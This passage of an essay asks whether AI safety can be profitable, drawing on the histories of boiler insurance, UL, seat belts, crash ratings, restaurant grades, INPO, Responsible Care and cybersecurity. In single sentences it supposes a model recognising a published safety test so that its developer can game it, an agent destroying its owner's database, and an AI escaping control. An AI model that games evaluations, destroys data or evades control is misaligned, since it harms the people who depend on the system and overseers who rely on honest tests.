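How soon the harm appears also matters. The owner of a faulty reactor loses money the same day, but the Boeing 737 MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash, and had become Boeing's best-selling jet. AI developers release new models every few months, so they can correct a visible fault much faster than Boeing could. But a hidden fault might persist through several generations of models, particularly if developers use each one to help build the next. By then, the developer would have earned most of the revenue from the first faulty model.

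Small safety vendors resemble the smaller airlines in Rose's study, since a bad year could force them to cut the slow, careful part of their work. The frontier developers are more like the metal mines during a boom. Anthropic can afford more testing, but its revenue is growing so quickly that each week of delay and each computer used for safety research costs it more in lost sales than it did a year earlier. Since its listing, Anthropic has also had quarterly forecasts to meet. Caskey and Ozel found that insurance costs and government contracts seemed to weaken the effect of such pressure, and both could apply to AI.

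In nuclear power, a plant owner's incentive to prevent an accident depends on how much of the loss the owner would bear. *Preparing for the Improbable*, by Dubin and Rothwell, notes that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island may have cost the plant's owner more than it cost the public, while Chernobyl did enormous damage outside the plant. Owners have good reason to prevent accidents like Three Mile Island even without a regulator. Many AI failures also hurt mainly the owner, such as when an agent ruins its owner's database. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon would be more like Chernobyl, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

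The comparison with AI fails for the worst harms. Researchers could study these industries because failures were frequent enough to count and people were still alive to count them. After the second MAX crash, regulators grounded the fleet, Boeing compensated some of those it had harmed, and its engineers corrected the software. These responses would be impossible after a disaster that killed most people or left an AI system beyond anyone's control. As with liability, the prospect of having to pay cannot deter companies from causing a disaster that would leave no company to pay.

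The prospect of future profits may restrain a frontier AI developer less than it restrains the owner of a nuclear reactor. A developer that expects to become worthless if a competitor gets ahead has little to lose by neglecting safety, much like the owner of a plant about to close who skips repairs. Its staff would still have a strong personal reason to be careful, because a catastrophe could kill them and their families. Boeing's engineers had a similar reason, since they flew on its planes, but it could not protect anyone from a danger the engineers had misjudged.

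## When safety has paid in other industries

Boeing lost billions of dollars by neglecting safety. Other companies have made money by providing it, some without any law pushing customers to buy it. Their records help test Ralston's claim that profit and safety converge as an industry matures, but only if one separates sales from results, because a safety product's sales may not reflect how much harm it prevents.

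### Boilers and electrical goods

In the 1850s a steam boiler exploded somewhere in the United States almost every four days, according to Munich Re's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler*. Factory owners expected to lose a boiler occasionally, along with one or two workers. In 1865 a boiler explosion on the *Sultana*, a Mississippi steamer, killed more than 1,800 people.

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in Connecticut the next year. Its founders had spent years discussing how to combine inspection with insurance. According to Munich Re, they expected inspections to make boilers safer, and insurance to give owners a reason to allow the inspections and to guarantee their quality. An association in Manchester, England, had started inspecting boilers in 1855, but it didn't cover losses, so it lost no money if its inspectors missed a crack.

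Insurance can give the company inspecting a boiler a financial reason to be strict. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a boiler has a 1% yearly chance of exploding and doing $10,000 of damage, so the insurer expects to pay $100 a year in claims. An inspection that costs $30 and halves the risk saves the insurer $50, for a net gain of $20. An inspector who works for the insurer and passes a bad boiler to please its owner costs the insurer money.

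The owner was mainly protecting a factory. Workers benefited because an explosion that killed them would also have wrecked the building. By contrast, an AI model that helps a stranger make a weapon might not damage anything its owner has insured.

In 1869 Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* printed the company's report that only one of the 2,500 boilers in its care had been damaged that month, and only slightly. This is weak evidence that insurance made boilers safer, because the company was describing its own work and careful owners were probably the most likely to buy a policy. Insurance also did not solve the problem for everyone. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people, and the state then wrote compulsory rules for boilers.

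Safety testing of electrical goods developed in a similar way. Insurers sent a young engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the wiring at the Chicago world's fair of 1893, and the next year he opened the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Fire insurers paid for its early work and would lose money if it approved equipment that started fires. Within a few decades it relied on fees from the manufacturers whose products it tested, which gave it the same conflict of interest that AI testers have today.

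UL has some protection from that conflict. It serves so many manufacturers that it doesn't depend much on any one of them, and its inspectors return to factories unannounced to check that the goods still match the approved sample. Its customers also have little choice about testing, because building codes and US workplace rules call for approved equipment. Wiring and circuit breakers improved over the same period, so it is hard to say how many fires UL prevented, but it has clearly succeeded as a business. Its commercial arm listed its shares in New York in 2024, and the nonprofit that owned it raised about $950 million. Reaching that point took 130 years, much longer than the ten a venture fund usually has.

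### Ford's safety campaign

Car buyers have a better reason than most customers to pay for safety, because a crash can hurt them and their families. In September 1955 Ford began advertising its 1956 models partly on their "Lifeguard" design. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that absorbed some of the force of a collision. Seat belts and a padded dashboard were optional.

The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* gives the usual account of Ford's safety campaign. The campaign did not raise car sales, and many people in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell." Ronan (1979), in *Seat Belts*, a history written for the US Department of Transportation, disputes this. One in seven new Ford buyers ordered belts, far more than the company had expected. At the Chicago motor show, 31% of people who wanted a Ford gave safety as their main reason.

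Ford did fall behind Chevrolet from late December, and in late January its top managers ordered the public relations department to play down safety. But Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year, while Ford had hardly changed its own. The whole industry built about a million fewer cars than in 1955, and each manufacturer's share of the market stayed roughly the same. Some Ford executives thought the safety campaign had added about 200,000 sales.

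Ronan makes a good case that safety did not hurt Ford. It is harder to show that safety helped, because Ford ran one campaign for a few months in an unusual year and sold the belts at a low price. Ronan says Ford supplied them at cost, and Ford says it sold the safety options below cost. One buyer in seven took the belts, which is a respectable start for a new accessory but still a small minority.

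The refusals look expensive in hindsight. Ford estimated that seat belts in every vehicle would cut road deaths from 40,000 a year to 20,000, and that a set of five cost a manufacturer about $25. Equipping the country's roughly 65 million vehicles with belts that lasted ten years would have cost about $8,000 per life saved. Ford's estimate was optimistic because it assumed that people would wear the belts, but even with a quarter of the benefit, the cost would have been only about $32,000 per life.

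Many buyers believed it was safer to be thrown out of a crashing car than to stay in it. Researchers at Cornell University had already found that being thrown out more than doubled the risk of a serious injury. Buyers who did want seat belts could not tell which ones worked. Ronan writes that Consumers Union, a nonprofit that rates products, tested 39 brands and failed two-thirds of them, including belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. University of Illinois Archives' *The Greatest Show of Love* (2022) adds that Ford and Nash, another carmaker, found customers taking the belts out of their cars.

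The law eventually got most Americans to wear seat belts, which Ford's advertisements had not done. Federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968, but in the early 1980s only about one American driver in seven wore one. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring people to wear them, and other states followed. *Traffic Safety*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, puts use at 91%, up from 66% thirty years earlier.

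### Volvo's patent and crash tests

Volvo is the favourite example of a company that did well by being safe. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed a seat belt that held the chest as well as the hips, and Volvo began fitting it in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design for free. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* credits the invention with saving at least a million lives worldwide, while the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* gives Volvo's own calculation as hundreds of thousands.

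The larger figure is believable as a count of everyone saved by a belt. The Regulatory Review's *Safety Standards Make an Impact* (2015) reports an official estimate that seat belts of all kinds saved 329,715 lives in the United States alone between 1960 and 2012. But such a count doesn't measure how many people would have died if Volvo had charged for the patent. Another three-point belt already existed, so competitors might have found a way round Bohlin's design, and the US patent would have expired by about 1980 anyway.

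Most of the benefit came later. NHTSA estimated that all vehicle safety technology had saved about 329,000 American lives by 2002 and about 614,000 by 2012, so nearly half the total came between those years. Volvo's decision to open its patent probably helped most in the 1960s and 1970s, when few people wore belts. Bohlin's research may have mattered more. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* describes his 1967 study of 28,000 accidents, which found that the belt cut the risk of injury or death by as much as 75%. The study helped persuade the US government to require the belt in front seats.

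Crash-test ratings help buyers judge how a car will behave in a collision, which they can't see for themselves. The US government began publishing test results in 1979 and, according to NHTSA, introduced star ratings in 1993. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a statistician at NHTSA, found that in head-on collisions between cars of similar weight, a belted driver whose car had done well in the tests was 20% to 25% less likely to die than one whose car had done badly.

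The tests also changed how companies designed cars, though not always as the testers intended. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. Most of the first cars it tested did badly, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. In 2016 the institute crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings. Only one protected the passenger as well as the driver, and some manufacturers had reinforced only the side they expected the institute to hit.

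An AI developer could do the same with a published safety test, and more easily, because a model can sometimes recognise the test. The insurance institute at least had an easy way to check, and a reason to check, because its funders pay for injured passengers too.

Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* credits the fall in deaths to both regulation and consumer information. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that its standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths from 1968 to 2019 at a cost of about $1 trillion, or around $1.2 million per death prevented. NHTSA was assessing its own rules, and carmakers would probably have fitted some of the equipment anyway, but the contrast with Ford's one buyer in seven is still large.

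### Restaurant grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within weeks the county voted to make restaurants display a card with their latest hygiene grade. Inspectors had been scoring kitchens for years, but diners had rarely seen the results.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), linked those scores to the restaurants' tax records. Before the cards, better hygiene did not raise a restaurant's revenue. Once restaurants had to display a standard card in the window, an A grade raised revenue by 5.7%, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. A B grade raised it by less than 1%, and a C lowered it slightly. With hygiene now affecting revenue, inspection scores rose by 5.3%.

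Some of the rise in scores probably came from lenient inspectors. An A required 90 points, and after the grade cards were introduced, an unusual number of restaurants got exactly 90. Jin and Leslie think inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant would otherwise have just missed the grade. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of A grades in Los Angeles rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had also favoured figures that just passed, but the factories paid them, whereas these inspectors worked for the county.

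*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the result that made the study famous, a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, does not hold up. Supporters often cited that figure as cities from New York to Seoul adopted grades. Southern California had a huge salmonella outbreak that peaked around 1994, and admissions were still falling from that peak when the grades arrived. The original method showed the same apparent benefit in nearby counties that had not introduced grades. The numbers were also small, with only 300 to 430 such admissions a year in Los Angeles County.

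In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading: Reply*, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that illness fell relative to central and northern California, but accept that the fall is not statistically significant relative to the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles rules may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. This possible spillover doesn't explain why the decline began before the grades did. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, which still stand. The cards gave restaurants a financial reason to score well, but it remains uncertain whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

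### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

Companies sometimes try to police each other. The US nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls INPO's success surprising and attributes it to the companies' fates being tied together. A utility executive quoted in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) said "we sink or swim together".

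The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for oil companies and described how it worked as of 2010. About 20 inspectors, many borrowed from other operators, spent two weeks at each site every two years. Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every plant's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain the grade at that meeting. The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged well-rated plants less.

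INPO could also turn to a regulator. In the 1980s its inspectors found operators asleep on the job at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. When the owner's response did not satisfy INPO, its complaints helped lead the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to order a shutdown. INPO then criticised the reopening plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs.

World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports the results INPO's chief executive presented in 2010. Since the 1980s, automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year at a typical reactor to none, and workers' radiation doses had fallen to a sixth of their earlier level. Output had risen from 63% of the maximum to 91%, so operators had also made money from running their plants well. Every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no outsiders to compare with, and the regulator and the sale of many reactors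 also changed the industry in those years. But the improvement is large, and INPO's pressure on bad plants is well documented.

The chemical industry's version, Responsible Care, had a similar origin. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The main American trade association adopted the programme in 1989 and required its roughly 180 member companies to follow more than 100 management practices. It let them set their own pollution targets and assess their own progress.

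*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, weighting emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and line of business. Members tended to be dirtier than similar companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the simpler comparisons they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer significant when the paper compared each company with itself over time. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully report progress that the programme had not caused.

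Responsible Care covered more than emissions, and it might have improved emergency planning or the transport of chemicals, which the study didn't measure. The oil spill commission cites a more favorable analysis, according to which executives of leading companies pressed the laggards to comply. But by 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short, and one of its board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

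The main difference from INPO is that a chemical company could enjoy the programme's good name while doing little, because no outsider checked and nothing happened to companies that fell short. A nuclear operator who tried this would have to answer to its competitors, its insurer and possibly the regulator. Devanney, who writes about nuclear power, argues that INPO membership was voluntary only in theory, since a plant outside it would have struggled to get insurance. He adds that American law makes reactor owners help pay for each other's accidents.

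The fates of chemical companies were also linked, but less closely than those of nuclear operators. Approval of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s, but customers kept buying chemicals. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can repair a reputation by changing what people think instead of what companies do. A second meltdown might have closed every reactor in the country, and advertising would not have reopened them.

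The chemical association later added some of what had been missing. In a reply quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it said it had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King says programmes work when members fear outside pressure and someone impartial checks on them.

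If AI companies set up their own version of INPO, competition law would limit how far they could punish each other for breaking a joint agreement. King and Lenox found the same obstacle in the chemical industry. INPO got round it partly because it could rely on a regulator with the power to close a plant. The Frontier Model Forum has no such regulator to call on in the United States.

### Computer security

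Ralston considers computer security a closer parallel to AI than aviation is, and his fund has also backed Chimera Cybersecurity, which uses AI to defend small businesses. The comparison works well for predicting sales, but much of the security market grew out of rules that made companies pay for harm they could previously ignore or hide.

California's breach-notification law, in force from 2003, made companies tell people when someone had stolen their personal data. The data broker ChoicePoint had sold records to criminals posing as businesses, and in 2005 it at first notified only the victims in California, because no other state required it to. The outcry led other states to pass similar laws, and by 2018 all fifty had one. A company that could once have kept a theft quiet now had to pay for letters, lawyers and investigators, so it had more reason to pay to protect its data.

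In 2011, Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti measured the effect of state breach-notification laws, using complaints to the Federal Trade Commission and the different dates on which states passed the laws. The laws cut identity theft from data breaches by about 6%, a real benefit but smaller than one might expect from rules that helped to build an industry. Part of the reduction may have come from victims who cancelled their cards after getting a notification letter.

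In 2004 Visa, Mastercard and other card companies agreed on a common security standard and imposed it by contract. Shops that broke it risked fines from their banks. This created steady work for assessors, but it also gave shops a reason to seek the cheapest certificate. Target, an American retailer, passed its assessment in September 2013. Within three months thieves had taken the details of 40 million cards from its tills. Target had also bought software that detected the attack, but its staff did not act on the warnings.

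A later rule worked better because it shifted the fraud losses themselves. From October 2015, a US shop that could not read chip cards had to cover certain counterfeit fraud that the bank would previously have covered. Shops bought chip readers, and by 2019 Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at shops with readers had fallen by more than 80%. Criminals turned to online purchases, where a chip doesn't help, so total fraud fell by much less.

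Spending on security is a poor measure of safety if the spender doesn't bear the losses. Ross Anderson, who helped found the economics of security, noticed that British banks spent more on cash machine security than American banks but suffered more fraud. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was lying, while British banks could usually blame the customer. Apparently, British bank staff grew careless because they could dismiss complaints.

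Insurers were slow to do for cybersecurity what they had done for boiler safety. In 2019 Romanosky and colleagues examined the pricing formulas that American cyber insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers charged small companies a flat rate, and many based the price on the customer's revenue, with only modest adjustments for its security. After a wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, insurers began refusing to cover companies that lacked basic protections such as a second login step. But security is harder to inspect than a boiler, because weaknesses are harder to see than cracks and attackers keep looking for new ones after the inspection.

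Nobody can say with much confidence whether all this spending has reduced losses. Reported cybercrime losses in the United States rose from $1.4 billion in 2017 to $16.6 billion in 2024, according to the FBI, while security budgets grew every year. Much of that was investment fraud that no corporate firewall would stop, people now do far more online, and losses might have been much worse without the spending. But the $300 billion spent on security is also a cost, and it reflects how insecure computers are as much as how well anyone protects them.

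Some people complain that security companies profit from lasting insecurity. These companies earn subscriptions by detecting attacks on flawed software and would earn less if the software had fewer flaws. In 2006, when Microsoft stopped other companies' programs from altering the core of some versions of Windows, the security companies McAfee and Symantec protested, and McAfee bought a full-page newspaper advertisement. They had a fair point, since Microsoft was starting to sell its own security products and their software needed that access to work, but they were also defending a business that depended on Windows needing protection. Such deep access is also risky. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software, which had deep access to Windows, crashed about 8.5 million computers.

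The flaws that attackers exploit come mostly from software makers, who have long been able to disclaim liability for them, so it would be unfair to conclude that security companies want their customers to be attacked. Jen Easterly, then head of the US cybersecurity agency, argued in 2024 that the country needed more secure products rather than more security products. The same could happen in AI. Developers might release models with known weaknesses and leave customers to buy filters and monitors from other companies. The safety industry would then appear to be thriving even though the models still had those weaknesses.

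### Where AI safety products stand

The table compares these cases on five conditions that seem to make safety more profitable. AI safety products have two rows because the conditions are very different for a tool that stops an agent from deleting a customer's files and one meant to prevent a catastrophe. The entries are judgements, and for some of them the opposite answer would also be reasonable.

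| Case | Quality can be observed | Payer bears the loss | Harm comes soon | Regulator or insurer behind the standard | One firm's accident hurts all | Did harm fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured boilers | By inspectors | Yes | Often | Insurer, later the law | No | Probably |
| UL-approved goods | Through the mark | At first | Often | Both | No | Probably |
| Ford's belts, 1956 | Hardly | Yes | Rarely | No | No | Little, until laws came |
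| Crash ratings | Through tests | Mostly | Rarely | Both | No | Probably |
| Restaurant grades | Through the card | Yes | Within days | Regulator | No | Disputed |
| INPO | By other operators | Largely | Often, as shutdowns | Both | Yes | Probably |
| Responsible Care, to 2000 | Hardly | Rarely | Not always | No | Partly | No faster than elsewhere |
| Computer security | Poorly | Partly | Not always | Partly | Rarely | Unclear |
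| AI: customers' own failures | Partly | Mostly | Usually | Beginning | Rarely | Too early to say |
| AI: catastrophic risks | Hardly | Only a small part | Perhaps not for years | Barely | Possibly | Unknown |

Products that guard against customers' own failures look most like computer security, though they might become more like boiler safety if insurers learn to judge AI agents well. Products that guard against catastrophe have the weakest position in the table, except perhaps on the last condition. A disaster at one frontier developer could lead to strict laws for all of them, as another Three Mile Island would have for nuclear operators. But the operators founded INPO only after Three Mile Island had frightened them. That accident killed nobody at the time, and AI developers can't count on their first warning being as mild.
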